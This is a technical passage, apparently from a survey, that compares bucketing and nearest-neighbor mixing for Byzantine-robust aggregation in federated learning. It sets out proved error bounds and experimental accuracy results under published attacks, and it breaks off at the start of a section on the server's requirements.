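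Gaucher and colleagues treat the output of any (f, κ)-robust rule as an inexact gradient, which lets them use existing theorems about optimization with errors. Their result applies to strongly convex losses, which curve upward at a rate of at least some μ > 0. They also allow heterogeneity to grow with the gradient, up to

$$G^2+B^2\|\nabla L\|^2.$$

If κB² < 1, the distance to the lowest possible loss shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches

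$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{\mu\,(1-\kappa B^2)}.$$

The condition κB² < 1 is another reason to mix. The true coefficients of the medians and Krum are close to 1 or higher in large federations, so for these rules the condition fails once B² is much above 1, even with a single attacker. NNM makes κ′ small when attackers are rare. For the geometric median with one attacker in 100, the proved coefficients satisfy the condition for B² up to 0.24 without mixing and 2.4 with it.

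### Random batches and momentum

Full gradients are expensive, so clients usually compute gradients on random batches. With NNM, the bound that Allouah and colleagues prove for random batches and momentum has 36κ′G² as its lasting term. It limits the expected squared honest gradient at a model picked at random from the whole run. The slowest of the vanishing terms is of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{K\Delta}{T}\left(\kappa'+\frac{1}{n-f}\right)},$$

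where σ² bounds the noise variance within a client. A smaller κ′ therefore lowers both the remaining error and the number of rounds needed to average out the noise.

As with bucketing, momentum removes only the noise. For momentum parameter β, the expected variance of the honest momentum vectors is at most

$$3\left(G^2+\frac{(1-\beta)(n-f+1)}{(1+\beta)(n-f)}\,\sigma^2\right).$$

As the planned number of rounds grows, the theorem sets β closer to 1, and the noise term goes to zero. Mixing and the robust rule together multiply the noise and heterogeneity terms by κ′, and nothing else reduces the effect of the heterogeneity term.

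This guarantee holds in expectation, like the one for bucketing with momentum, but the expectation is over fewer random choices, namely the batches and the final choice of model. NNM followed by an (f, κ)-robust rule also has an error bound that holds for every input. The high-probability theorem of Islamov and colleagues requires such a bound, which is why it excludes bucketing.

The improvement depends on how robustness is defined. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* combines NNM with normalised momentum, in which the server uses only the direction of the aggregate and sets the step length separately. This keeps training stable when the smoothness constant grows with the gradient. In the best round, the expected length of the honest gradient is at most 4κG plus terms that shrink at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}$. Here κ relates the rule's error to the average distance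 of honest updates from their mean, with neither quantity squared.

For this κ, the analysis of NNM needs the further assumption that no honest update is farther from the honest mean than C times the average distance, because a single client can account for nearly all of the spread. Suppose one of m honest clients sends a large number a and the rest send 0. A server that ignores this client misses the mean by a/m. This error is a small fraction of the standard deviation, which is about $a/\sqrt m$, but about half of the average distance, which is about 2a/m. When there are many honest clients, leaving out a few therefore causes little error relative to the spread under the squared definition, but under the unsquared one the error can be a constant fraction of the spread unless C is small. The assumption always holds with C equal to the number of honest clients, but the resulting coefficient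 is then large.

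## How far do the mixed rules remain from the lower bound?

Bucketing and nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM) reduce the error of the medians and Krum to order f/n, the lowest order any rule can reach, but the constant factors are large.

### The constants when attackers are rare

To compare the two methods fairly, we measure both in units of V, the variance of the honest updates about their mean. V is the natural unit because the lower bound for every rule is f/(n − 2f) times V. This factor is about δ when attackers are rare.

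The proved κ of the geometric median alone is then about 4. Adding NNM multiplies κ + 1 = 5 by 8f/(n − f), which is about 8δ, so the combined coefficient is about 40δ, or 40 times the lower bound.

Bucketing with the geometric median, at its best bucket size, has a bound of about 35δV. Karimireddy and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of ρ², the squared distance between two honest updates, which is about 2V. In their units the same bound has a constant of about 18, and anyone who set that beside NNM's 40 would overrate bucketing by a factor of two. The 35 also holds only on average over shuffles, whereas the 40 holds in every round. (The limit itself applies to random rules too. If the honest updates are all zero, their variance is zero, so the rule has to return 0 in every shuffle, and the rest of the argument goes through unchanged.)

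The gap is four times as wide for a whole training run, because the lower bound for every algorithm is (1/4) · f/(n − 2f) · G², while the guarantee for gradient descent with a robust rule is κG². The guarantee for NNM with the geometric median is therefore 160 times the lower bound.

With more attackers the guarantee for NNM gets worse than having no mixing at all. Take 17 clients and four attackers, a setting that Allouah and colleagues used in their experiments. The geometric median alone, NNM with the geometric median, and the limit come to

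$$4\left(\frac{13}{9}\right)^2\approx 8.3,\qquad \frac{32}{13}\,(8.35+1)\approx 23,\qquad \frac49\approx 0.44.$$

Bucketing does no better here. For buckets of two the bound averages about 41 over all shuffles, so the best bucket size is one.

The break-even share for NNM follows from the same formula. Write t = f/(n − f). Mixing lowers the bound when 8t(κ + 1) < κ, and with κ = 4/(1 − t)² this becomes

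$$8t+2t(1-t)^2<1.$$

The solution is t < 0.104, or fewer than about 9.4% attackers. For Krum, the break-even share is 9.8%. This share cannot exceed one ninth for any rule, because 8t must be below 1 however large κ is. With 17 clients, NNM therefore improves the guarantee only when the server is configured to tolerate a single attacker.

### How much of the gap comes from the proofs?

A coefficient of 23 is an upper bound, and the true one may be far smaller. The input that limited MultiKrum gives a lower limit here too, with f honest clients at −1, the other n − 2f at 0, and all attackers just below +1. The group around each 0 contains the zeros and the attackers, and so does the group around each attacker, so n − f of the mixed vectors are close to f/(n − f). The medians, Krum and the trimmed mean all return that value, while the honest mean is −f/(n − f). Dividing the squared error by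 the honest variance gives

$$\kappa^*\ge\frac{4f}{n-2f},$$

where κ* is the smallest coefficient for which the rule is robust. So when attackers are rare, NNM with the geometric median is really somewhere between 4 and 40 times the limit.

For the coordinate-wise median it is possible to do much better, because its own coefficient has an exact value when n is odd. Suppose that in one coordinate the median exceeds the honest mean by D. At least (n + 1)/2 of the received values are at or above the median, and at most f of these come from attackers. So at least h = (n + 1)/2 − f honest values exceed the honest mean by D or more. The remaining honest values must balance them, and the variance is smallest if exactly h values are at +D and the other (n − 1)/2 share one value below the mean. Then V = D²h/((n − 1)/2), and the worst ratio of squared error to variance is

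$$\kappa^*=\frac{n-1}{n-2f+1}.$$

Attackers reach it by sending large values against this arrangement. Squared errors and variances both add up over coordinates, so the result also holds for vectors.

With 17 clients and four attackers the exact value is 1.6, and the earlier proof gave 8.3. Put into NNM's formula, the exact value turns the mixed coefficient into 16f/(n − 2f + 1), which is less than 16 times the limit. It also shows where mixing changes the worst case of the coordinate-wise median, and in which direction:

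- If 16f < n − 1, NNM lowers the coefficient.
- If 4f ≥ n − 1, NNM raises it, by the example above.
- In between, these arguments don't decide.

Four attackers among 17 clients fall under the second case. NNM raises the coefficient from 1.6 to at least 1.78.

Yet NNM helped a great deal in practice in this setting. In the 2023 experiments of Allouah and colleagues on handwritten digits, with very different class mixes across clients, the coordinate-wise median's accuracy under the worst of five attacks was 19.5% without mixing and 75.2% with it. These results are consistent with the coefficient, which describes the most harmful arrangement of updates. In that arrangement, honest clients' updates occupy two points on a line and the attackers' updates lie just inside a threshold. Real gradients have thousands of coordinates and there is no reason to expect them to line up like that, and none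 of the five attacks searches for such an arrangement.

Later experiments don't isolate the effect of mixing. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) trained on sorted digits with three attackers among 20 clients (15%), and their method reached between 86% and 96% accuracy. The results show that training can succeed at attacker shares well above break-even, but every run used NNM, so there is no run without mixing to compare against.

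The bounds establish that no attack can cause an unlimited error, and they show how the error scales as attackers become rarer or honest clients more alike. They are a poor basis for choosing between two methods, because a larger bound can come from a looser proof as well as from a worse method. They can also be useless as forecasts. A bound of 23G² allows a gradient norm of 4.8G, and an untrained model may already be within that limit.

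### Clipping instead of dropping

Gaucher and colleagues write mixing as a correction that subtracts from each update $x_i$ a robust sum of its differences from all updates. A better robust sum lowers the constant. The method comes from robust gossip, in which nodes of a peer-to-peer network correct their vectors by comparing them with their neighbors'.

Their definition of a robust sum has two parameters. Let the vectors $z_1,\dots,z_n$ have weights $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n$. A function F is a (b, ρ)-robust summation if, for every set S whose complement has a total weight of at most b,

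$$\Big\|F-\sum_{i\in S}\omega_i z_i\Big\|^2\le\rho\,b\sum_{i\in S}\omega_i\|z_i\|^2.$$

(This ρ is a plain number and has nothing to do with the distance ρ² above.) For mixing, every weight is 1/(n − f), so b = f/(n − f). The vectors are the differences $x_i-x_j$, and their weighted sum over the honest clients j is exactly $x_i-\bar x_S$. The error of the robust sum is therefore also the distance from the mixed vector $y_i$ to the honest mean:

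$$\|y_i-\bar x_S\|^2\le\rho\,\frac{f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\|^2.$$

Averaging over the honest clients i turns the right-hand side into 2ρf/(n − f) times V. Gaucher and colleagues call this coefficient the contraction factor. As before, it multiplies κ + 1 after mixing.

NNM drops the f longest differences, which gives ρ = 4 and a factor of 8f/(n − f). The best mixing step that Gaucher and colleagues list has ρ = 2 and a factor of 4f/(n − f). Clipping achieves this by shortening every difference longer than τ to τ, where τ is the length of the 2f-th longest difference. At least f of the 2f longest differences belong to honest clients. Clipping leaves each of these honest differences with length τ, so it removes at most their total length minus fτ. The attackers' clipped differences add at most fτ. The error is therefore at most the total length of up to 2f honest differences,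 divided by n − f. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives ρ = 2.

With four attackers among 17 clients, the coefficient for the geometric median drops from 23 to 11.5. That is still above the 8.3 without mixing, but the break-even share nearly doubles, from 9.4% to 17.8%. The earlier single-pivot procedure, which averages the updates nearest to the rule's output, has the same coefficient, 4f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

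In the nine-client example, clipped mixing limits the median's squared error to 1/16, compared with about 1/4 for NNM. But an attacker that sends an update of one million causes this maximum error under clipped mixing, because clipping shortens the update without removing it. NNM has no error in this case because it leaves the update out of every honest group.

Clipped mixing also points to a better method that needs no mixing. Each mixed vector is the result of one step of centered clipping that starts from a client's own update. Gaucher and colleagues instead start from a single guess, repeat the step and choose the clipping radius afresh each time as the 2f-th largest distance. This removes the old difficulty that centered clipping needs a radius fitted to the unknown spread of the honest updates. If D is the current distance from the honest mean, one step leaves a squared error of at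 most

$$\frac{2f}{n-f}\,(D^2+V),$$

and repetition brings the coefficient down to 2f/(n − 3f). When attackers are rare, that is only twice the limit. The cost is that the guarantee requires fewer than a third of the clients to be Byzantine. The authors call it the Huber rule, after the loss it minimises.

| Proved coefficient | 1 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 4 of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.125 | 0.44 |
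| Geometric median | 4.08 | 4.46 | 5.06 | 8.35 |
| with best buckets (on average) | 0.35 | 1.78 | 3.56 | 8.35 (no buckets) |
| with NNM | 0.41 | 2.30 | 5.39 | 23.0 |
| with clipped mixing | 0.21 | 1.15 | 2.69 | 11.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 3.85 |
| Huber rule | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 1.60 |

In all four columns the two unmixed rules at the bottom have better guarantees than any mixed version of the geometric median.

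### Why should mixing help the trimmed mean?

The trimmed mean already has a coefficient of order f/n, and NNM worsens its bound, from 3.85 to 11.9 with four attackers among 17 clients. But in 2023 experiments with the same numbers of attackers and clients, Allouah and colleagues found that NNM raised the trimmed mean's accuracy under all five attacks. Accuracy rose from 36.9% to 94.8% against attackers that trained on wrong labels, and from 27.5% to 84.8% against attackers that reversed the sign of their gradients. The gain was small, from 76.2% to 79.0%, against A Little Is Enough, an attack that stays within the normal variation of honest updates.

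They conjecture that an average-case analysis could explain the improvement, and one easy case supports this. Suppose every attacker's update is farther from each honest update than the honest updates are from one another. The n − f nearest neighbors of an honest update are then exactly the honest updates, so NNM replaces every honest update with the honest mean. The honest inputs to the rule now have no variance, so any (f, κ)-robust rule returns that mean without error. The trimmed mean on its own is biased because, even if it removes all the attackers at the top of a coordinate, it also removes f honest values at the bottom.

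Suppose 13 honest clients send vectors with very many coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and four attackers send +2 everywhere. Without mixing, the trimmed mean is about 0.43 too high in a typical coordinate, and its squared error is about 0.21V. With NNM the error is zero, because the attackers are too far away to enter any honest group. To do damage, they must instead send values just below +1. They then enter every group but shift the result by only about 4/13, or 0.31, and the squared error is about 0.11V. On these updates, mixing roughly halves the error from the more damaging of the two attacks, although it triples the worst-case bound.

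This example covers only one distribution and two attacks, so it illustrates the conjecture but doesn't prove it. It fits the experiments, where the smallest gain came against the attack designed to stay close.

In the later work on robust gossip, clipped mixing has a contraction factor of about 4δ when attackers are rare, and the trimmed mean's κ is about 6δ. Since κ + 1 is then close to 1, the combination has a coefficient of about 4δ, a third less than the trimmed mean alone. The combination still improves on the trimmed mean until the share of attackers reaches about 10.8%. Mixing can therefore improve even the worst-case guarantee of the trimmed mean, though NNM's constant is too large to show this. The gain is far too small to account for a rise from 37% to 95%.

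### When the error floor disappears

Even a rule with the best possible constant would leave an error of order (f/n)G² as long as the honest clients' gradients still differ at the best common model. If the gradients agree there, this error can vanish, which is the case G = 0 of the earlier bound on heterogeneity, $G^2+B^2\|\nabla L\|^2$.

The earlier inequality for gradient descent shows the mechanism. The squared aggregation error is at most κ times the heterogeneity, so part of it is now proportional to the progress made in the same round:

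$$L(\theta_{\text{new}})\le L(\theta)-\frac{1-\kappa B^2}{2K}\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2+\frac{\kappa G^2}{2K}.$$

If κB² < 1, every round still makes net progress apart from the last term. Adding up over T rounds bounds the average squared gradient by

$$\frac{1}{1-\kappa B^2}\left(\kappa G^2+\frac{2K\Delta}{T}\right),$$

which goes to zero when G = 0.

For example, suppose eight honest clients all have their lowest loss at x = 0, but four have a loss of x²/2 and four have 3x²/2. Their gradients are x and 3x, and B² is 1/4. Whatever a ninth, malicious client sends, the median lies between x and 3x. With a step size of 1/4, the model therefore moves at least a quarter of the way to 0 in each round, so the attacker can slow training but can't stop it from converging.

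With random batches and momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues need a stricter condition, B² < 1/(60cδ), where c is the constant of the agnostic robust aggregator. Since c = κ/(2δ), this means 30κB² < 1. For NNM with the geometric median and one attacker in 100, this condition permits B² up to about 0.08, compared with 2.4 for full gradients. A lower bound from 2024, which Gaucher and colleagues use as their benchmark, rules out any useful guarantee once f/n exceeds 1/(2 + B²). The tolerable attacker share is therefore below one half whenever B² is positive, and it is 20% for B² = 3. At one attacker in 100, the lower bound rules out a guarantee only when B² exceeds 98. The constants therefore matter more here than they did for the floor, because they determine whether the proof gives convergence at all.

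Real models may meet the condition if they are overparameterized, since a large enough model may fit every client's data at once. In experiments published in 2022, Karimireddy and colleagues widened the layers of a network for handwritten digits, using the geometric median as the robust rule, and found that B² fell as the network grew. Wider networks also reached a lower training loss despite the attackers.

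That is encouraging, but B² can fall and still be above the threshold. Karimireddy and colleagues remark that allowing a larger constant term always permits a smaller B². The theorem then applies, but the larger constant brings back the floor.

Smaller models usually still have an error floor. For convex losses, Gaucher and colleagues show that G² can be set to twice the average squared length of the honest clients' gradients at the best common model, so it is zero only if that model is also best for each client. They trained a regularised logistic regression, which can't be optimal for every client, on digits with 40 honest clients and one attacker. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, the training loss levelled off above its minimum, as the theory predicts.

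### What changes under weaker smoothness assumptions

When the smoothness constant may grow with the gradient, the bound of Bolatov and colleagues leaves an error of 4κG, with κ measured in unsquared distances. For NNM the coefficient becomes

$$\kappa'=(8\kappa+4)\,\frac{f}{n-f}\,C,$$

where C limits how far any honest update may be from the honest mean, as a multiple of the average distance.

The geometric median's unsquared κ is 2(n − f)/(n − 2f). With one attacker in 100, this is 2.02, and NNM changes it to about 0.20C, which is an improvement if C is below about 10. With three attackers among 20 clients, as in the experiments by Bolatov and colleagues, κ is 2.4 and NNM changes it to 4.1C. Since C is at least 1, mixing can't improve the guarantee in the setting where they used it.

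For a fixed C, this floor on the gradient's length falls in proportion to the attacker share. The two-worlds argument shows that the length can't fall faster than the square root of the share, but that argument relies on honest clients with rare data, whom a small C excludes. In the world of rare data, a share δ of honest clients hold all the unusual data, and their distance from the mean is 1/(2δ) times the average. With 1% such clients, C is 50, and NNM's coefficient is about 10, five times worse than without mixing.

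This definition worsens the coordinate-wise median's proved coefficient by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters, because the proof has to convert sums over coordinates into ordinary distances. The small digit classifier in these experiments has about 109,000 parameters, so the factor is about 330. The coefficient after NNM also includes this factor.

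## Do the mixing steps help in real training runs?

In most published comparisons, both mixing steps raise accuracy, sometimes by tens of percentage points. But in some runs bucketing made a good aggregation rule perform much worse, and in others nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM) failed under extreme heterogeneity. The outcome depends mostly on the share of attackers and on whether they adapt to the server's method.

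### Buckets of two on sorted digits

Karimireddy and colleagues (2022) reran the two experiments in which the unmixed rules had failed, this time with buckets of two. Clients sent gradients without momentum, and the reported accuracy is averaged over the last 150 steps and three random seeds.

Under the mimic attack, with five attackers among 25 clients and the digits split by class, bucketing raised accuracy from 78.93% to 91.17% for the geometric median, from 64.27% to 78.60% for the coordinate-wise median and from 37.33% to 53.15% for Krum. It also reduced the variation in the geometric median's accuracy between seeds from about 9 points to half a point.

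With no attackers and imbalanced digits, bucketing raised test accuracy from 80.36% to 95.59% for the coordinate-wise median, from 82.60% to 97.34% for the geometric median, and from 89.90% to 93.27% for Krum. The four most common digits make up about 94% of that thinned test set, so the models trained with bucketing and either median must have correctly classified at least some images of a fifth digit. When clients held randomly mixed data, bucketing changed no rule's accuracy by more than 1.3 points in either experiment.

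Krum's guarantee did not cover the mimic test, because five attackers can contaminate five of the 13 buckets, which is more than the limit of a quarter. Pairing clients also helps Krum less than its 16-point gain suggests, because Krum still returns a single vector, now the average of two clients' vectors. Each client in this experiment held mostly one digit, so every step trains on two or three digits at most.

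Bucketing helped centered clipping only slightly, raising its accuracy under the mimic attack from 91.53% to 92.56%. The plain average still did slightly better than every robust rule, so the experiment measures how well bucketing recovers the accuracy that robust rules themselves lose. It provides little evidence about protection against an attack that would ruin the average.

A broader test on the same 25 clients covered five attacks, with and without momentum. Bucketing improved almost every rule under every attack, and the geometric median with buckets and momentum came close to the accuracy reached without an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that combination for servers that can't find a good clipping radius.

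These attacks were mild too. In one of them, inner product manipulation, the attackers send a negative multiple of the honest mean, here −0.1 times. Five such attackers among 25 clients leave the plain average at

$$\frac{20-5\times0.1}{25}=0.78$$

times the honest mean, so training merely takes shorter steps. Wang and colleagues make the same objection, that the ordinary average can handle an attack of this strength.

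### Four attackers among 17 clients

In a harder test in 2023, Allouah and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 800 steps with momentum of 0.9 and 17 clients, four of them Byzantine. They drew each client's mix of digits from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which leaves most clients with images of only a few digits. Each figure is an average over five seeds. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.03% accuracy.

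Three of the five attacks have a fixed form: attackers train on wrong labels, reverse the sign of the honest mean, or mimic an honest client. In the other two, A Little Is Enough (ALIE) and Fall of Empires, attackers adapt by trying a range of strengths at every step and using the one that moves the server's output farthest from the honest mean. Fall of Empires rescales the honest mean, as inner product manipulation does.

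| Rule | ALIE (tuned) | Fall of Empires (tuned) | Wrong labels | Reversed sign | Mimic | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 10.28 | 12.76 | 51.17 | 86.78 | 10.19 |
| with buckets | 44.78 | 36.10 | 56.21 | 47.54 | 94.92 | 36.10 |
| with NNM | 78.30 | 70.07 | 93.07 | 82.44 | 97.69 | 70.07 |
| Geometric median | 92.01 | 65.61 | 93.94 | 57.86 | 96.85 | 57.86 |
| with buckets | 39.83 | 44.73 | 96.22 | 91.30 | 97.68 | 39.83 |
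| with NNM | 81.26 | 75.27 | 94.23 | 86.33 | 97.17 | 75.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 68.74 | 19.48 | 33.34 | 27.96 | 64.01 | 19.48 |
| with buckets | 55.86 | 42.80 | 70.16 | 50.96 | 94.43 | 42.80 |
| with NNM | 80.52 | 75.20 | 93.42 | 85.10 | 97.38 | 75.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.16 | 69.96 | 36.87 | 27.45 | 89.83 | 27.45 |
| with buckets | 55.86 | 42.80 | 70.16 | 50.96 | 94.43 | 42.80 |
| with NNM | 79.04 | 79.91 | 94.75 | 84.78 | 96.02 | 79.04 |

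NNM gives the highest accuracy in 16 of the 20 combinations of rule and attack. With NNM, each rule's worst accuracy is between 70% and 79%, so the choice of rule matters much less than without mixing.

All four exceptions involve the geometric median. Under ALIE, it scores 92.01% with no mixing and 81.26% with NNM. Under each of the three fixed attacks, it does best with bucketing, by five points when the attackers reverse the sign.

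In the last column, bucketing raises the worst case of three rules and lowers it only for the geometric median, from 57.86% to 39.83%. Allouah and colleagues conclude from this column that bucketing is unreliable, but the results are more favorable than that suggests. Over the whole table, bucketing beats the unmixed rule in 14 of 20 cases. Five of the six losses are under the tuned attacks, and the sixth, Krum against reversed signs, is well within the variation between runs.

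That variation is large. Under Fall of Empires, the coordinate-wise median with buckets scored 42.80% ± 21 points. NNM's three-point gain for the trimmed mean under ALIE means little when each figure varies by eight or nine points. Gaps of 30 points or more are stronger evidence of a real difference.

### Why pairs help against fixed attacks and hurt against tuned ones

A simplified version of this experiment reproduces much of the pattern for the geometric median. In this version, the 13 honest updates are all equally far from their mean and from one another. The four attackers all send the same vector, whose offset from the honest mean is perpendicular to every honest update's offset. Distances are in standard deviations of the honest updates, and a is the attackers' distance from the honest mean.

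Without mixing, the geometric median returns the attackers' vector exactly if

$$\frac{13a}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}\le4,$$

which holds up to a ≈ 0.32. The left-hand side is the combined pull of the honest updates back toward their mean, and the 4 is the pull of the attackers. If the attackers move farther out, the error stays at 0.32.

The attackers can also send the honest mean with its sign reversed. When clients hold very different data, the honest mean is short compared with the spread, so a is small and the geometric median steps in exactly the wrong direction. Either mixing step prevents this. With NNM, all four attackers enter every group of 13 and the error is 4/13 of a, so the output still points the right way, at 38% of the honest mean's length. With buckets of two, the error is about 0.27a in the two thirds of shuffles that put the four attackers in separate buckets. In the experiment,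 accuracy under this attack was 57.86% without mixing, 86.33% with NNM and 91.30% with buckets.

A tuned attacker looks for the most damaging distance instead:

| Geometric median | Largest error, in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|
| No mixing | 0.32 |
| With NNM | about 0.33 |
| With buckets of two, attackers in separate buckets | about 1 |

NNM excludes the attackers from every honest group once a exceeds about 1.08, so the attackers' best choice is just below that value, where the error is 4/13 of 1.08. Bucketing in pairs has no such cutoff. The attackers can move four of the nine bucket averages as far out as they like, and only the five clean averages limit the median.

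By this calculation, NNM should have little effect on the geometric median against a tuned attack, and pairs should hurt it badly. In the experiment, NNM gained ten points under one tuned attack and lost eleven under the other, while buckets came last under both. Real gradients are much less symmetric than those in the calculation, so it can suggest how the methods will rank but not how accurate they will be. It also doesn't explain why the geometric median did so well without mixing under ALIE, at 92%.

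### Was the comparison fair to bucketing?

Allouah and colleagues set the bucket size to ⌊n/(2f)⌋, which is 2 for 17 clients and four attackers. This gives nine buckets, up to four of them contaminated, so the effective attacker share can reach 44%. By the bound for the geometric median, clients should not be bucketed at all when 24% of them are Byzantine, as they are here. The test therefore runs bucketing close to its breakdown point, where the theory behind it predicts poor results.

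However, Karimireddy and colleagues recommend a bucket size of two, and they had reported that it still worked well as the attacker share approached a quarter. A server operator who followed their advice would have used the configuration tested here. I think this makes it a fair test of their advice, though it doesn't show the method at its best.

The table also contains fewer independent results for bucketing than it seems to, because the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean with buckets have identical results in every column. Trimming drops the four largest and four smallest of nine bucket averages in each coordinate, which leaves only the median, as it also does with two attackers and buckets of four. Without bucketing, the trimmed mean averages nine updates per coordinate. Losing that averaging may be part of the reason why its accuracy under ALIE falls from 76.16% to 55.86% with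 bucketing.

The table records the highest test accuracy that each run reached at any of its 800 steps. A server under attack can't identify that step unless it holds clean test data, so the figures are optimistic for every method. They probably overstate the accuracy of unstable runs the most, since those runs have more chances of a brief high. Bucketing reshuffles at every step, so reporting the highest accuracy is more likely to have narrowed NNM's lead than widened it.

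The tuned attacks make the comparison fair, since the attackers search for the best strength against each method. The tuning also explains much of the disagreement with the earlier paper, where Karimireddy and colleagues also ran ALIE, but at one small, fixed strength, and found that bucketing helped.

The comparison lacks a test with few attackers, where the bounds favour buckets most. In the runs with six and eight attackers among 17, the bucket size is 1, so bucketing does nothing. Allouah and colleagues repeated the four-attacker test with full gradients instead of random batches and saw the same pattern, so batch noise does not account for NNM's advantage. NNM also performed consistently well with three other rules, including MultiKrum.

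### Colour photographs, and the error at each step

CIFAR-10 is harder to learn, so Allouah and colleagues used milder heterogeneity there, with Dirichlet parameters of 1 and 10. They trained for 2,000 steps with two, three or four attackers among 17 clients. Random guessing among the ten classes gives 10% accuracy.

With two attackers running the tuned ALIE attack and a parameter of 1 (less uniform data), bucketing with either median ended near 10% accuracy. Krum with bucketing did better but stayed below every NNM combination and varied more. Raising the parameter to 10 made the data nearly uniform and improved the NNM runs markedly, but bucketing stayed at 10% with the coordinate-wise median and barely reached 30% with the geometric median.

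Under the other four attacks, all the methods reached good accuracy, and NNM mainly helped by reaching it faster. When the attackers trained on wrong labels and the data was nearly uniform, NNM's learning curves almost matched those of plain averaging without attackers.

The runs that failed under ALIE with 12% attackers used buckets of four, so they don't show how buckets of two would have done. Buckets of two should tolerate that share of attackers.

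In the same setting, Allouah and colleagues measured the error at each step, and it was lower with NNM throughout, under both tuned attacks. This error is more direct evidence than accuracy because it is the quantity that the theory bounds. However, once a run has failed, its model and honest gradients differ from those of a run that succeeded, so only the early steps compare the methods on similar inputs.

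### A stronger attack on buckets, and NNM at 45% attackers

Wang and colleagues (2026) compared runs with and without each mixing step against attackers that send large vectors, which the earlier experiments had not done. They used MNIST and 20 clients, sorted half of the data by digit and distributed the rest at random. The attackers again used inner product manipulation, but their vectors were several times as long as the honest mean (seven times with six attackers).

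Every rule with bucketing failed once there were more than four attackers, while the same rules without bucketing tolerated at least six. This limit matches the worst case for buckets of two, in which five attackers among 20 clients contaminate five of the ten buckets and leave no clean majority. That happens in 52% of shuffles.

NNM, by contrast, improved accuracy when there were many attackers. The rules without it lost accuracy above six attackers, while those with it remained accurate with nine, or 45% of the clients. NNM improves the geometric median's proved coefficient only when attackers make up less than about 9% of the clients. At least under this attack, it helped in training far above that share.

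NNM lost its advantage when heterogeneity was extreme. With six attackers, it improved the medians and the trimmed mean as long as at most 60% of the data was sorted, but all of these combinations failed beyond 80%. Wang and colleagues explain that hostile updates are more likely to be among an honest client's nearest neighbors when heterogeneity is that high.

In the symmetric arrangement from before, for example, attackers that send −7 times the honest mean are eight times the mean's length away from it. Every honest group includes them once the mean is shorter than about an eighth of the honest standard deviation, which is more likely as clients' data diverge. Six attackers in a group of 14 then move its average by 6 × 8/14, or 3.4, times the mean's length, and the server steps backward.

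NNM can work on sorted data. It succeeded in the runs of Bolatov and colleagues on sorted digits, though those runs had half this share of attackers and used different attacks.

### Do newer rules make mixing unnecessary?

Wang and colleagues mainly propose a rule that needs no mixing. It minimises a truncated-quadratic loss, which grows with the squared distance to an update up to a radius and is constant beyond it. In practice, the server starts from an estimate of the mean, moves it using only the updates within the radius, and repeats. This is close to the single-pivot procedure described earlier, but uses a radius instead of a fixed number of neighbors. Under the large-vector attack, the proposed rule was more accurate than every competing rule, whether or not the competing rule was combined with either mixing step, for every number of attackers tested.

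They also ran six attacks against the unmixed rules. With six attackers among 20 clients, the worst accuracy over the six was as follows.

| Rule, without mixing | Half of the data sorted (%) | 70% sorted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated-quadratic rule | 93.42 | 92.07 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.80 | 9.21 |
| Trimmed mean | 75.35 | 10.29 |
| Krum | 50.30 | 10.21 |
| Huber rule | 9.82 | 9.82 |
| Geometric median | 9.55 | 9.39 |

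With half of the data sorted, the Huber rule beat the new rule under ALIE (95.11% vs. 93.42%) and under the mimic attack (96.26% vs. 94.95%). Both attacks send updates close to the honest ones, so discarding distant updates helps little and may remove honest ones. This table has no rows with NNM, so the evidence that the new rule beats NNM comes from only one type of attack.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, instead learn how much each client should count. The server adjusts one weight per client during training, favouring weights whose combined gradient step lowers the clients' weighted loss. It caps each weight and sets the weights of a fixed number of clients to zero. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds.

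Their experiments are much larger than the others, with 200 clients, 10% to 40% of them malicious, and five attacks. The baselines include bucketing combined with the geometric median, with centered clipping, and with Bulyan, which applies Krum and then a trimmed average. They do not include NNM.

On CIFAR-10 with moderate heterogeneity and 40% of clients training on wrong labels, learned weights reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the best baseline, Bulyan without buckets. With strong heterogeneity and 40% of clients sending reversed gradients, learned weights reached 59.38% and the best baseline 56.24%. In that setting, the geometric median and centered clipping diverged both with and without buckets. On MNIST, under a combination of attacks, the geometric median lost more than 31% of its accuracy as heterogeneity rose, with or without buckets.

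Bucketing could hardly have succeeded with 40% of 200 clients Byzantine. A random pair then has only a 36% chance of containing no Byzantine client, so most buckets are contaminated in practically every round. When 10% of clients are Byzantine, about 81% of pairs are clean, and Parsa and colleagues found several of the older defences still competitive at that share.

### Attackers that know the server's method

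Accuracy under a fixed attack is an unreliable measure of how much a mixing step helps, because the step changes which attack is strongest. Bucketing dilutes a modest hostile update by averaging it with honest ones, but it also leaves fewer honest vectors to counter an extreme update. An attacker that knows the server uses buckets can therefore do more damage by sending more extreme updates. This fails against nearest-neighbor mixing, where the attacker has to keep its updates just close enough to honest ones to be included in honest clients' groups.

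Mimic, the attack first used to argue for bucketing, did the least damage of the five attacks to every aggregation rule with a mixing step in the 2023 table. In 2022, bucketing appeared to hold up against ALIE at a fixed strength. But under the tuned version of ALIE, the geometric median with buckets had 39.83% accuracy on digits and was near chance on photographs.

A server can rule out attacks tuned to the actual shuffle, like the one Malinovsky and colleagues tested with Muon, by drawing its partition late. Attacks tuned to the method itself are harder to prevent, because the attacker only needs to know that the server uses buckets and roughly how large they are.

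## What must the server know, compute and see to use them?

A server can use the coordinate-wise or geometric median without estimating the number of attackers, but it needs that estimate if it adds either mixing step before the median. Nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM) also requires the server to compare every pair of updates, which some privacy protocols prevent.

### Guessing the number of attackers

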